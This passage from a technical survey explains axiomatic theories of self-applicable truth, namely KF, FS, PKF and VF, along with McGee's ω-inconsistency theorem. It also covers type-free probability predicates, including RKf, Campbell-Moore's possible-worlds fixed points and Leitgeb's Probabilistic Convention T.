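The sentence ρ, which is equivalent to "ρ is true or ρ is not true", falls between these. The smallest fixed point gives it no value, some larger ones make it true, and no consistent one makes it false. Fitting calls a fixed point intrinsic if it is compatible with every other fixed point, and proves that there is a largest intrinsic one. In that fixed point ρ is true, while τ has no value, since making it true or making it false would conflict with some other fixed point.

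### The price

λ has no value, but no true sentence of the language expresses this. "λ is not true" is λ itself, so it has no value. "λ is neither true nor false" also has no value, since it contains True(⌜λ⌝).

Kripke's construction fails if the language contains a predicate N(x) that is true of every sentence not on the true list and false of every sentence on it. Let δ be a sentence equivalent to N(⌜δ⌝). If δ is on the true list, N(⌜δ⌝) is false, and so is δ. If δ is not on the true list, N(⌜δ⌝) is true, so δ belongs on the list. Therefore no fixed point exists. N breaks monotonicity, because when a sentence gains the value "true", N changes from true to false of that sentence. A predicate for sentences without a value breaks monotonicity in the same way.

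Nik Weaver raises this point as an objection in *Truth and the Liar Paradox* (2011). He considers the sentence "This sentence does not evaluate as true at any stage of Kripke's construction", in a language able to describe the construction. We can prove this sentence, but Kripke's predicate cannot apply to it, so we can assert some things that we cannot call true. Philosophers call this the revenge problem. By Tarski's theorem, describing the construction requires a richer language, in this case set theory.

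Some logical laws also fail. "λ or not λ" has no value, and neither does "if λ, then λ", since that is short for "not λ or λ". In Łukasiewicz logic, "if λ, then λ" has degree 1. Bas van Fraassen's supervaluations recover the classical laws by counting a sentence as true if it is true in every classical way of filling in the missing values. "λ or not λ" is then true, although neither λ nor its negation is, so the usual rule that a disjunction is true only if one of its disjuncts is true no longer holds.

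### Two principles that cannot both hold

Kripke's construction produces a model. Someone who wants to *reason* with a truth predicate needs axioms. Two axioms look equally natural, for every sentence φ:

- True(⌜True(⌜φ⌝)⌝) ↔ True(⌜φ⌝)
- True(⌜¬φ⌝) ↔ ¬True(⌜φ⌝)

The two axioms are jointly inconsistent. To keep the proof short, let l be a name for the code of the sentence ¬True(l), and call that sentence λ. Kripke defends this kind of naming on the grounds that nobody would object to naming the string "Jack is short" Jack. By the axiom for negation, λ is true exactly if the sentence True(l) is not true. By the other axiom, True(l) is true exactly if λ is true. So λ is true exactly if it is not true.

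FS, which Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard introduced in 1987, keeps the axiom for negation. KF, named after Kripke and Solomon Feferman, keeps the axiom for repeated truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the full axioms of both. The table shows when a sentence of each form is true, with corner quotes omitted for brevity.

| Form of the sentence | True exactly if, in KF | True exactly if, in FS |
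|---|---|---|
| An equation | it is correct | it is correct |
| ¬φ | (see the rows below) | φ is not true |
| Negated equation | the equation is incorrect | – |
| ¬¬φ | φ is true | – |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are true | φ and ψ are true |
| ¬(φ ∧ ψ) | ¬φ or ¬ψ is true | – |
| φ ∨ ψ | φ or ψ is true | φ or ψ is true |
| ¬(φ ∨ ψ) | ¬φ and ¬ψ are true | – |
| for all n, φ(n) | every φ(n) is true | every φ(n) is true |
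| ¬(for all n, φ(n)) | some ¬φ(n) is true | – |
| for some n, φ(n) | some φ(n) is true | some φ(n) is true |
| ¬(for some n, φ(n)) | every ¬φ(n) is true | – |
| True(φ) | φ is true | (no axiom, only rules) |
| ¬True(φ) | ¬φ is true | – |

A dash means that the FS axiom for ¬φ already covers the case. Both theories also contain PA, with induction for formulas that contain True. In place of an axiom for True(φ), FS has two rules of inference, which allow one to infer True(⌜φ⌝) from a theorem φ, and φ from a theorem True(⌜φ⌝). Because the rules apply only to theorems, one can't use them to derive the conditional "if φ, then φ is true" by assuming φ.

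### KF: classical reasoning about a partial notion

The KF column restates the strong Kleene rules and the condition that defines a fixed point. The standard natural numbers form a model of KF when True holds of exactly the sentences on the true list of a Kripke fixed point. Every sentence is classically true or false in this model, and True does not hold of the sentences that have no value in the fixed point.

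Since λ is ¬True(l), the last row of the table, with λ for φ, shows that KF proves that λ is true exactly if ¬λ is. Many versions of KF add an axiom that no sentence is true together with its negation, which holds in Kripke's own fixed points. These versions prove that neither λ nor ¬λ is true. But "λ is not true" is λ itself, so they prove λ and also prove that λ is not true.

A drawback of KF is that its theorems and the sentences it proves true obey different logics. KF's logic is classical, so it proves "λ or not λ", but it can't prove that this sentence is true without also proving that both λ and ¬λ are true. One therefore can't in general infer that a sentence is true from the fact that KF proves it.

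This trouble affects what a truth predicate is for, which includes stating in a single sentence that a theory is sound. KF proves that sentence for PA. For KF itself, the sentence is "everything that KF proves is true", and *Iterated Reflection over Full Disquotational Truth* (Fischer, Nicolai and Horsten 2017) explains what happens when one adds it to KF. Since KF proves "λ or ¬λ", that disjunction must be true. So λ or ¬λ is true, and in KF this implies that both are. The extended theory has models, but True applies to a contradiction in all of them, which rules out every fixed point that Kripke would accept.

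In return, KF is very strong. Logicians measure the strength of such theories by how much of Tarski's hierarchy each can reproduce. After the finite levels, the hierarchy can have a level ω with a truth predicate for everything at those levels, followed by ω+1, and so on through ω², ω^ω and beyond. The ordinal ε₀ is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Feferman showed in 1991 that KF reproduces every level below ε₀ with a single, unsubscripted truth predicate. KF therefore proves many arithmetical sentences that PA does not.

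KF holds for all of Kripke's uncountably many fixed points, so it does not single out the smallest. John Burgess added an axiom scheme under which whatever satisfies KF's axioms for truth holds of all true sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this makes the theory much stronger, but some of its models with the ordinary numbers still interpret True as a larger fixed point. The smallest fixed point is too complex for any list of axioms to capture.

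### PKF: partial logic throughout

Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten proposed PKF ("partial KF"), a theory that uses strong Kleene logic throughout. It is a system of inferences from assumptions to conclusions, with the axioms of PA, an induction rule for all formulas, and KF's clauses for truth, stated as inferences that run in both directions. In particular, for every sentence φ, one may infer "φ is true" from φ and φ from "φ is true", even under an assumption.

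The liar paradox doesn't arise in PKF. The classical argument assumes λ, infers that λ is true and hence that ¬λ, and concludes ¬λ without the assumption. PKF doesn't allow that last step, or the argument that λ or ¬λ must hold. Both steps remain valid for sentences without True, because PKF proves "φ or not φ" for every arithmetical sentence φ.

PKF proves a sentence exactly when it proves that the sentence is true, but it is weaker than KF. One measure is how much transfinite induction each theory proves. Transfinite induction up to a given ordinal is the principle that if a property holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then it holds of every ordinal below the given one. For formulas that contain True, KF proves this up to any ordinal below ε₀, and PKF only up to any ordinal below ω^ω.

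So a mathematician who restricts logic only for sentences with True can lose some theorems that don't mention truth. This weakens the defence Field's side offered for Łukasiewicz logic, that someone who never talks about truth loses nothing. Such a person keeps every classical rule but loses the results that can be proved only by reasoning about truth. Some authors count this in KF's favour. KF proves more sentences true than PKF does, and every sentence it proves true is on the true list of every fixed point.

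Fischer and colleagues showed how to recover the lost strength. They start from a very weak theory whose only principles for truth are the two inferences between φ and "φ is true". Its logic is slightly weaker than PKF's and also allows for sentences that are both true and false. On its own, the theory proves no new arithmetic. They add a rule of reflection on the theory's own inferences, then do the same for the resulting theory. Two rounds recover all of PKF and more transfinite induction than PKF has, and further rounds reach the strength of KF. In this setting, two ways to trust a theory are equivalent, namely inferring φ from a proof that φ is provable and inferring from such a proof that φ is true. They are not equivalent in classical theories like KF.

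### FS: classical truth by revision

Unlike in KF, the sentences that FS proves true obey classical logic, as does FS itself. FS proves φ exactly when it proves that φ is true. It also proves that either λ or ¬λ is true, but it can't prove which. If it proved λ, it would also prove that λ is true, which contradicts λ. A proof of ¬λ would lead to a contradiction in the same way.

A variation on Kripke's procedure, known as the revision theory of truth, explains why FS is consistent. It starts with the standard natural numbers and any set of sentences as the list for True. Each step evaluates every sentence classically, so that True(⌜φ⌝) is false whenever φ is not on the list, and then replaces the list with the sentences that came out true. The liar sentence joins the list at one step and leaves it at the next, forever.

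After the first revision, the list is the set of sentences true in some classical model, so all the axioms in the FS column hold. If a sentence φ holds from some revision on, whatever the starting list, then True(⌜φ⌝) holds from the next revision on. Conversely, if True(⌜φ⌝) holds from some revision on, then φ holds from one revision earlier. A proof in FS uses the rules only finitely often, so every theorem holds after enough revisions. Since 0=1 never holds, FS is consistent, and all its arithmetical theorems are true.

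FS is also weaker than KF. Halbach showed in 1994 that it reproduces exactly the finite levels of Tarski's hierarchy, and Sheard showed that dropping either rule does not weaken it. Another drawback is that no number of revisions makes all of FS's theorems hold, although each one holds after enough revisions.

### McGee's theorem

Vann McGee proved in 1985 that FS, which Friedman and Sheard had yet to publish, belongs to a large family of ω-inconsistent theories. Such a theory contains basic arithmetic, lets one infer "φ is true" from a theorem φ, and proves three principles for all sentences φ and ψ:

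- **Consistency:** if ¬φ is true, φ is not true.
- **Conditionals:** if φ → ψ and φ are true, so is ψ.
- **Generalisation:** if φ(n) is true for every n, then "for all n, φ(n)" is true.

All three follow from the axioms of FS. KF escapes the theorem, because it can't infer "φ is true" from a theorem φ.

Stern (2018), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, sets out a short version of the proof. Let Trueⁿ(φ) be φ with n occurrences of "it is true that" in front, so that True⁰(φ) is φ. Arithmetic can compute the code of Trueⁿ(φ) from n and the code of φ, so we can define

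$$\mathrm{True}^\omega(\varphi) \;:=\; \text{for every } n,\ \mathrm{True}^n(\varphi) \text{ is true.}$$

For φ = 0=0, this is the sentence in the table above that gets its value only after all the finite passes. Two facts about it follow:

- **(a)** If True^ω(φ), then φ is true. This is the case n = 0.
- **(b)** If True^ω(φ), then True^ω(φ) is itself true. For every n, Trueⁿ⁺¹(φ) is true, and this is the sentence "Trueⁿ(φ) is true". By the principle for generalisation, it is true that for every n, Trueⁿ(φ) is true.

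Now use the diagonal lemma to find a sentence γ that is equivalent to "not every finite iteration of 'true' applied to me holds":

$$\gamma \leftrightarrow \neg\mathrm{True}^\omega(\gamma).$$

Inside the theory:

1. If γ is true, then ¬True^ω(γ) is true. This applies the inference to "is true" to the equivalence, and then the principle for conditionals.
2. So if γ is true, True^ω(γ) is not true, by the consistency principle.
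3. So if γ is true, then ¬True^ω(γ), since by (b) True^ω(γ) would be true if it held.
4. By (a), if True^ω(γ), then γ is true, and so ¬True^ω(γ) by line 3.
5. Therefore ¬True^ω(γ), and γ follows.

Since γ is a theorem, so are "γ is true", "'γ is true' is true", and so on. The theory thus proves, for each particular n, that Trueⁿ(γ) is true. But by line 5, it also proves that for some n, Trueⁿ(γ) is not true. So the theory is ω-inconsistent, and no model with only the ordinary numbers satisfies it.

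This happens in the revision procedure. If the starting list is empty, the list after n revisions contains the first n of the sentences γ, "γ is true", "'γ is true' is true" and so on, and none of the others. So γ holds at every finite stage, but the number that makes it hold keeps growing. In a model of the whole theory, that number has to be nonstandard. The sentence H, equivalent to "Pr(⌜H⌝) < 1", has the same effect on a reflectively consistent P.

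ω-inconsistency also stops FS from affirming its own soundness. Suppose we add the sentence "everything that FS proves is true". FS can prove that for every n, Trueⁿ(γ) is provable in FS. By the new sentence, every Trueⁿ(γ) is then true, which contradicts line 5. For KF the corresponding sentence only rules out models, but for FS it leads to outright inconsistency.

### McGee's theorem from Löb's theorem

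Stern shows that McGee's result follows from Löb's theorem. The derivation uses the ω-rule, which takes the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), … and infers "for all n, φ(n)". A theory that becomes inconsistent with one use of this rule is ω-inconsistent.

Leave out the consistency principle. With the ω-rule, True^ω then satisfies the three derivability conditions that Löb's theorem requires of a provability predicate:

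- If φ is a theorem, so is True^ω(φ). One infers each Trueⁿ(φ) in turn and applies the ω-rule.
- If True^ω(φ → ψ) and True^ω(φ), then True^ω(ψ). This uses the principle for conditionals at each n.
- If True^ω(φ), then True^ω(True^ω(φ)). This repeats (b) for each n.

So Löb's theorem holds for True^ω, that is, if the theory proves "if True^ω(φ), then φ", it proves φ. Since 0≠1 is a theorem, it is true, and the consistency principle then implies that 0=1 is not true. By (a), ¬True^ω(0=1). The theory therefore proves "if True^ω(0=1), then 0=1", and by Löb's theorem it proves 0=1.

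Without the consistency principle, some of these theories are ω-consistent, so the ω-rule alone does not cause the problem. The argument is the same as the proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, except that truth iterated through all finite levels replaces provability. After drafting the note, Stern learned that Hannes Leitgeb had made essentially the same point in 2001.

### How the theories compare

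Andrea Cantini's theory VF (1990) axiomatizes Kripke's construction with supervaluations, as KF does with the strong Kleene rules. It is far stronger than KF, but it has to drop the axiom that a disjunction is true only if one of its parts is.

| Theory | Logic | Strength | The liar | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS | Classical | All finite levels of Tarski's hierarchy | It or its negation is true; FS can't prove which | The ordinary numbers as a model |
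| KF | Classical, but strong Kleene for what it calls true | All levels below ε₀ | Both it and its negation are true, or neither is | The step from φ to "φ is true" |
| PKF | Strong Kleene | Transfinite induction only below ω^ω | PKF proves neither it nor its negation | Classical logic for sentences with True |
| VF | Classical | Greater than KF | Neither it nor its negation is true | True disjunctions need not have a true part |

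KF is better than FS for someone who wants to prove as much as possible and is content with the ordinary numbers. Someone who wants to treat every theorem as true must choose between FS, which requires nonstandard numbers, and PKF, which uses an unfamiliar logic.

### Weaver's system with meaningfulness and assertibility

Some of the revenge problem comes from treating "the liar has no value" as settled. Weaver (2025), in *A Formal System for Reasoning about Assertibility, Truth, and Meaningfulness*, leaves open whether it has one. The system, ATM, has predicates for truth (T), meaningfulness (M) and assertibility (A) that apply to its own sentences. A sentence is assertible if a rational person could be compelled to affirm it.

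The T-scheme appears in the form

$$M[\varphi] \rightarrow A[\varphi \leftrightarrow T[\varphi]],$$

so it is assertible for every meaningful sentence. Three other principles matter for the liar. If a sentence is not meaningful, it is assertible that it is not true. Anything assertible is meaningful. And a compound sentence is meaningful exactly if its parts are. There is no law that whatever is assertible is the case. The system allows only the inference from a *theorem* A[φ] to φ.

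Let L be the sentence ¬T[L].

1. Suppose L is meaningful. Then L ↔ T[L] is assertible. L is ¬T[L], so ¬T[L] ↔ T[L] is assertible, and so is 0=1.
2. Suppose L is not meaningful. Then it is assertible that L is not true. But that is L, so L is assertible and hence meaningful, a contradiction. So L is not *not* meaningful.

In classical logic the double negation would cancel, L would be meaningful, and 0=1 would be assertible and therefore a theorem. ATM uses intuitionistic logic, in which one cannot generally infer φ from ¬¬φ, so the argument stops at the double negation. Weaver proves that ATM is consistent by building up a set of rejected sentences that contains 0=1, contains no axiom, and never forces the rejection of a theorem. Both "L is meaningful" and "L is not meaningful" are in this set, so ATM proves neither.

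Weaver's abstract accurately describes a self-applicative truth predicate that the T-scheme characterises, but this is not a counterexample to Tarski's theorem. The scheme is conditional on the sentence being meaningful, and no theorem of ATM is ungrounded in Weaver's sense, which concerns only circular uses of T. The language has no quantifiers and no arithmetic, so it can't express generalisations such as "everything that PA proves is true", which are the main use of a truth predicate. It contains the liar sentence only because Weaver adds a constant that names it.

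The system also proves that 0=1 is not *un*assertible, since if 0=1 were unassertible, step 1 would refute the claim that L is meaningful, contrary to step 2. Weaver reads this constructively, as saying that we cannot rule out that 0=1 is assertible, and gives it as the reason to doubt that whatever is assertible holds. A reader who does not share the constructive reading will see this result as a serious drawback of declining to say whether the liar is meaningful.

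### Does Kripke leave too much undefined?

Christiano and his co-authors complained that Kripke's approach leaves too many self-referential sentences undefined, with no bound on how many. The smallest fixed point gives no value to any liar, truth-teller or Curry sentence for a false conclusion, and the diagonal lemma yields infinitely many of each. Larger fixed points can give values to truth-tellers and to sentences like ρ, but never to the liar. If Kripke is right about risky sentences, nobody could give a bound in advance, because which sentences are undefined depends on what people happen to have said.

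Undefinedness is most damaging when it spreads from sentences like λ to the general laws of truth. The sentence "for every sentence x, if x is true, then x is true" has no value in any fixed point Kripke would accept, because its instance for x = λ has no value and no instance is false. The same goes for "no sentence is both true and false".

Some generalizations about truth still have a truth value in the smallest fixed point. For example, "Every theorem of PA is true" is true there, because every sentence either is not a theorem of PA or is an arithmetical truth, which enters the extension of True at the first stage. So True can express the soundness of a theory, which is what logicians wanted it for, as long as the theory does not itself contain True.

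A reflectively consistent P does better on individual sentences, since a probability is more informative than no value. But P has a counterpart to Kripke's undefined cases, since it leaves open whether a probabilistic liar's probability is below its threshold. On general laws, the comparison is less favourable to the 2013 construction than the complaint implies. P gives probability 0 to the sentence that states its own reflection principle, although the principle is true of P, whereas the corresponding laws in Kripke's theory only lack a value. Kripke's predicate also gives "φ is true" exactly the same value as φ, and it works with the standard natural numbers. Logicians have since applied his method to probability, to combine some of the advantages of both approaches.

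## Axioms and models for a probability predicate that applies to itself

In 2012, a year before the draft by Christiano and his co-authors, Hannes Leitgeb proposed extending theories of type-free truth to probability. He gave axioms for a probability predicate that applies to sentences containing it, and Campbell-Moore credits him with the beginnings of a revision semantics for such a predicate. Outer reflection compares the symbol Pr with a function P outside the language, whereas Leitgeb and the logicians who followed him mostly ask which laws Pr itself can obey and how to interpret it.

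### Predicate or operator

Many logics of probability use an operator instead of a probability predicate. The operator turns a sentence φ into the sentence "φ has probability at least 1/2", as "not" turns φ into ¬φ. It attaches to φ itself and not to a name for φ, so the diagonal lemma doesn't apply to it and no sentence can refer to its own probability.

A language that treats probability as an operator can't generalise about sentences. Campbell-Moore's example of what it can't express is "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief", meaning degrees other than 0 and 1. An operator can't be applied to the variable that "some" requires. An infinite list of sentences can replace "every tautology has probability 1", but no list can replace a claim that *some* sentence has a property. A typed hierarchy has a similar problem, since each of its probability symbols covers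 only the sentences of lower languages. One could add quantifiers over propositions to the operator language, but Campbell-Moore points out that if these range over what the language's own sentences express, they amount to a truth predicate, and self-reference returns.

A language with a probability predicate and some arithmetic can express both the generalisations and the probabilistic liar. Campbell-Moore thinks a language should have such self-referential sentences anyway, because ordinary speakers can produce them by accident. Suppose Smith, a candidate for prime minister, says he has little trust in anything the election's eventual winner says today. If Smith wins, he has made a claim about his own credence in that very claim.

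Treating probability as an operator doesn't remove the difficulty either. In an example that Campbell-Moore adapts from Hilary Greaves, Alice's boss will promote her if and only if her degree of belief that he will is below 1/2. We can add this as an axiom in an operator language, and the sentence "Alice gets the promotion" then behaves like the liar G with p = 1/2. Anyone who thinks Alice's situation is possible needs a theory of such sentences, whether they use an operator or a predicate.

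### The axioms of RKf

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, set out a minimal theory called RKf, for "reflexive Kolmogorov finite". They intended it as a neutral background against which philosophers could test disputed principles about rational belief.

Cieśliński and colleagues began from two principles about truth that together lead to a contradiction, as David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed in 1960. The first is that if φ is true, then φ. The second is that we can infer "φ is true" from a proof of φ. FS keeps this inference, while KF gives it up. In their theory of probability 1, Cieśliński and colleagues keep the inference and reject "if φ has probability 1, then φ". A theorem about rational probability is presumably a necessary truth and deserves probability 1, but a person may reasonably give probability 1 to something she has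 just observed, even though it could have been otherwise.

RKf has seven groups of axioms and a rule:

1. The usual axioms for the rational numbers, including PA for the natural numbers, with schemes such as induction extended to formulas that contain Pr.
2. Pr is a function.
3. Only sentences have probabilities, and these lie between 0 and 1.
4. If φ(x) is a formula without Pr, then φ(t) has probability 1 exactly if φ holds of the number that t names.
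5. A disjunction is at least as probable as each of its disjuncts.
6. Pr(⌜φ ∨ ψ⌝) = Pr(⌜φ⌝) + Pr(⌜ψ⌝) − Pr(⌜φ ∧ ψ⌝).
7. Pr(⌜¬φ⌝) = 1 − Pr(⌜φ⌝).
8. From a proof of φ, infer Pr(⌜φ⌝) = 1.

Axiom 4 rules out uncertainty about mathematics, because every sentence without Pr gets probability 0 or 1. One can add empirical facts to RKf as premises but not as axioms, since rule 8 would make a rational person certain of any fact added as an axiom.

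These axioms imply that if φ → ψ has probability 1, ψ is at least as probable as φ. If we read φ → ψ as ¬φ ∨ ψ, axioms 6 and 7 give 1 = 1 − Pr(⌜φ⌝) + Pr(⌜ψ⌝) − Pr(⌜¬φ ∧ ψ⌝). So Pr(⌜ψ⌝) = Pr(⌜φ⌝) + Pr(⌜¬φ ∧ ψ⌝), and the last term is never negative.

### Which principles RKf tolerates

Suppose we add the axiom that if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1. The sentence H, equivalent to "Pr(⌜H⌝) < 1", refutes the extended theory:

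1. The theory proves "if Pr(⌜H⌝) = 1, then ¬H", by the definition of H.
2. By rule 8, this conditional has probability 1.
3. So if "Pr(⌜H⌝) = 1" has probability 1, ¬H has probability 1.
4. By the new axiom, if Pr(⌜H⌝) = 1, then "Pr(⌜H⌝) = 1" has probability 1.
5. So if Pr(⌜H⌝) = 1, then ¬H has probability 1 and H has probability 0, which is a contradiction. Therefore Pr(⌜H⌝) < 1.
6. This is equivalent to H, so the theory has proved H, and rule 8 gives Pr(⌜H⌝) = 1, contradicting line 5.

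Cieśliński and colleagues tested several other principles in the same way.

| Principle | Can one add it to RKf as an axiom? |
|---|---|
| If φ has probability 1, it has probability 1 that it does | No |
| If φ has probability below 1, it has probability 1 that it does | No |
| If it has probability 1 that φ's probability is below 1, then φ's probability is below 1 | No |
| If it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1, then φ has probability 1 | Yes |
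| Every sentence that the theory proves has probability 1 | No |
| Given that φ's probability is a, φ has probability a | No |

The principle in the second row also fails because of H. If Pr(⌜H⌝) were below 1, "Pr(⌜H⌝) < 1" would have probability 1, and so would H. The theory therefore proves Pr(⌜H⌝) = 1. By rule 8, it also proves that "Pr(⌜H⌝) = 1" has probability 1, so ¬H has probability 1 and H has probability 0, which is a contradiction.

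The failure in the fifth row is more surprising, because rule 8 already gives probability 1 to each theorem separately. Suppose a theory S that extends RKf proves the general statement that every theorem of S has probability 1. S also proves Pr(⌜0=1⌝) = 0, so it proves that 0=1 is not a theorem of S. S therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

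Cieśliński and colleagues left open a weaker principle, under which φ has probability 1 *given* that S proves φ, whenever "S proves φ" has positive probability. Axiom 4 seems to rule this out. "S proves φ" is a statement of arithmetic, so it has probability 1 if S proves φ and 0 otherwise. Conditioning on a sentence with probability 1 changes no probabilities, so the weaker principle reduces to the one that Gödel's theorem rules out.

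The last row matters most to philosophers. Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that a rational person should defer to her future self: her probability for φ today, given that her probability for φ tomorrow will be a, should be a. A weather forecaster who follows this rule may say that the chance of rain is 60%, and that there is a 70% chance that this evening's figure will be 80%. She must then expect this evening's figure to average about 13% in the remaining cases, since 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.13 is about 0.6.

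Critics object that the rule has bad consequences for someone who expects to take a drug that will convince her she can fly. Van Fraassen thought the rule should be uncontroversial with "today" in place of "tomorrow", but H refutes that version too. If "Pr(⌜H⌝) = 1" had positive probability, H would have probability 1 given that sentence, which is impossible because the two are incompatible. So "Pr(⌜H⌝) = 1" has probability 0, and since it is equivalent to ¬H, Pr(⌜H⌝) = 1. Rule 8 then gives "Pr(⌜H⌝) = 1" probability 1, a contradiction. Even under the original rule, someone who also follows RKf and won't change her probabilities can't be certain that she won't.

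David Lewis's Principal Principle, which requires a person to defer to objective chance in the same way, has the same problem. ILLC's *22 April 2013, Logic Tea, Catrin Campbell-Moore* (2013), the abstract of a talk in Amsterdam, lists the principle's inconsistency among the features of her approach. Suppose a sentence A is equivalent to "the chance of A is below 1/2". Given that the chance of A is exactly 0.3, A is certain, so a person who defers to chance and gives A a probability of 0.3 is making a mistake.

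### What the consistency of RKf is worth

RKf proves no new mathematics, and it has a model with the ordinary natural numbers. Cieśliński and colleagues prove this by relating RKf to a version of FS without the axioms for "for all" and "for some". The model comes from the revision procedure for truth, starting with an empty list. The sentences that are true from some finite stage on are extended to a complete consistent theory. Sentences in that theory get probability 1, and all others get probability 0.

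This function takes only the values 0 and 1, so it cannot satisfy outer reflection. It also always gives H the wrong value, because H is false in the model if its probability is 1 and true if its probability is 0. RKf's consistency is therefore much weaker evidence that a language can describe its own probabilities than the 2013 theorem is. RKf is deliberately weak because it is a background theory, and a refutation carried out in it also applies to every stronger theory.

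Cieśliński and colleagues also describe a stronger theory, RKσ, which uses the real numbers and adds the Gaifman condition. In RKσ, "has probability 1" meets all the requirements of McGee's theorem. The Gaifman condition ensures the one for generalisations, that if every φ(n) has probability 1, so does "for all n, φ(n)". RKσ is therefore ω-inconsistent, although it proves nothing false in pure mathematics. Cieśliński and colleagues regard ω-inconsistency as nearly as bad as inconsistency, so they recommend RKf.

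If we add to RKσ that every probability is 0 or 1, we recover FS, with "has probability 1" in the role of "is true". The paper makes the stronger claim that RKσ alone can reproduce FS, by a translation that ignores all values except 0 and 1. The published sketch has a gap, because FS requires one of H and ¬H to be true, but if both have probability 1/2, neither counts as true under the translation.

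### Worlds with probabilities

Campbell-Moore starts from Kripke's construction instead of FS. Her models contain a set of possible worlds, each of which has the ordinary natural numbers and settles the facts that don't involve truth or probability. Each world also assigns every world a weight, which represents how probable a person in the first world considers the second.

In her example, someone draws a ball from an urn with equal numbers of yellow, blue and red balls, and tells a person only whether it is yellow. There are three worlds, one for each colour. In the yellow world, the person gives weight 1 to that world. In the blue and red worlds, the person gives weight 1/2 to each of those two worlds.

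The construction evaluates sentences in passes, as Kripke's does, but keeps a true list and a false list for each world. It needs one new rule. In a given world:

- "Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≥ α" is true if the worlds where φ is already true have a total weight of at least α.
- It is false if the worlds where φ is already false have a total weight above 1 − α.
- Otherwise it has no value yet.

For the urn, the first pass settles "the ball is blue". In the blue and red worlds, the second pass settles "the probability of blue is 1/2", and the third settles "'the probability of blue is 1/2' has probability 1". Because the rule is monotone, a sentence keeps its truth value once it is settled, and the passes lead to a fixed point.

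A sentence that remains undecided in some worlds may have only a range of probabilities, from the weight of the worlds where it is true to 1 minus the weight of the worlds where it is false.

### A liar in two worlds

Suppose it is raining in world *a* and dry in world *b*. In both worlds, the person assigns weight 0.3 to *a* and 0.7 to *b*. R is the sentence "it is raining", and G is a sentence equivalent to "it is not the case that Pr(⌜G⌝) ≥ 1/2".

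No ordinary assignment of true and false to G is consistent. The weights are the same in both worlds, so "Pr(⌜G⌝) ≥ 1/2" has the same truth value in both, and so does G. If G is true in both, its probability is 1, which makes G false. If G is false in both, its probability is 0, which makes G true.

Campbell-Moore's procedure starts with empty lists. "Pr(⌜G⌝) ≥ 1/2" becomes true only if the worlds where G is already true have total weight at least 1/2, and false only if the worlds where G is already false have total weight above 1/2. Both weights are 0 at first, so the sentence becomes neither true nor false, and each later pass gives the same result.

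| Sentence | In *a* (weight 0.3) | In *b* (weight 0.7) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | True | False | 0.3 |
| G | Undecided | Undecided | 0 to 1 |
| R or G | True | Undecided | 0.3 to 1 |
| R and G | Undecided | False | 0 to 0.3 |

Some sentences are undecided only under certain weights. Let J be equivalent to "it is raining, or it is not the case that Pr(⌜J⌝) ≥ 1/2". With the weights above, J is true in *a* and undecided in *b*, so its probability ranges from 0.3 to 1. If *a* has weight 0.6 instead, J is true in *a* after the first pass, which makes "Pr(⌜J⌝) ≥ 1/2" true everywhere on the second. J is then false in *b* and has a probability of exactly 0.6. J is therefore risky in Kripke's sense, because whether it is undecided in *b* depends on how probable the person thinks rain is.

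The weights also determine whether G itself has to be undecided. Suppose in each world the person is certain she is in the other one. We can then consistently make G true in *a*, because she gives it probability 0 there, and false in *b*, because she gives it probability 1 there. The smallest fixed point still leaves G undecided, but a larger one gives it these values. These values are possible only because she is wrong about her own probabilities in both worlds.

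### Introspection with a truth predicate

The fixed points are partial, but Campbell-Moore converts them into classical models by treating "Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≥ α" as false wherever it isn't on the true list. In the two-world example, this makes "Pr(⌜G⌝) ≥ 1/2" false, so G holds, but "G is true" does not. Some versions of KF similarly prove the liar sentence and also prove that it isn't true.

A person is introspective if she is certain of her own probabilities. In these models, the natural condition is that each world gives total weight 1 to worlds with the same weights as itself, as in the urn and rain examples. Even under this condition, Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≥ α can fail without its failure having probability 1. For example, Pr(⌜G⌝) ≥ 1/2 fails, but its failure is equivalent to G, whose probability is only known to lie between 0 and 1.

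Campbell-Moore restates the principle with a truth predicate:

$$\text{if } \text{``it is not the case that } \mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) \ge \alpha\text{'' is true, then it has probability 1.}$$

She does the same for "Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≥ α". Both versions hold in every introspective model. Whether such a sentence is true in a world at a fixed point depends only on that world's weights and on the lists, so if it is true in one world, it is also true in every world with the same weights, and these worlds have total weight 1. For G, the "if" part is false, so the principle holds trivially.

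Her reason for this formulation comes from Johannes Stern, who argues that only the truth predicate should be used to move between a sentence and its name. Michael Caie had used the clash between introspection and the probability axioms to argue against requiring degrees of belief to obey those axioms, and Campbell-Moore offers her version as a reply. It shows that the clash isn't inevitable, but it does so by exempting the sentences that caused it. An introspective person in these models has no definite opinion about G and isn't certain that they lack one.

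The ranges also break some laws of probability. "G or not G" is undecided in both worlds, so its probability ranges from 0 to 1, as does that of "G and not G". In her thesis, Campbell-Moore develops a variant that uses supervaluations, where "G or not G" has probability 1. The variant fits a view in epistemology on which a person's state of belief is a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Campbell-Moore takes this as a new argument for the view, because people with such beliefs can easily have opinions about self-referential sentences, while the usual semantics for precise probabilities doesn't extend directly to those sentences.

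The axioms for the version with ranges are those of KF, rules for how truth and probability interact, and laws for lower probabilities. They capture the models completely if the ω-rule is added. The construction doesn't cover conditional probabilities, so it can't yet express principles like van Fraassen's.

### Probability as the frequency of truth

The revision theory of truth suggests another way to arrive at 1/2. The liar sentence λ changes its truth value at every revision, so in the long run it is true half the time. In 2008, Leitgeb proposed defining the probability of a sentence as the limit of such frequencies. The language in this approach contains True but no symbol for the probability function P.

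Leitgeb's aim was a weakened T-scheme, which he called Probabilistic Convention T:

$$P(\varphi) = P(\mathrm{True}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)) \quad \text{for every } \varphi.$$

This fixes the liar's value. λ is equivalent to ¬True(⌜λ⌝), so P(λ) = 1 − P(True(⌜λ⌝)) = 1 − P(λ), and P(λ) = 1/2.

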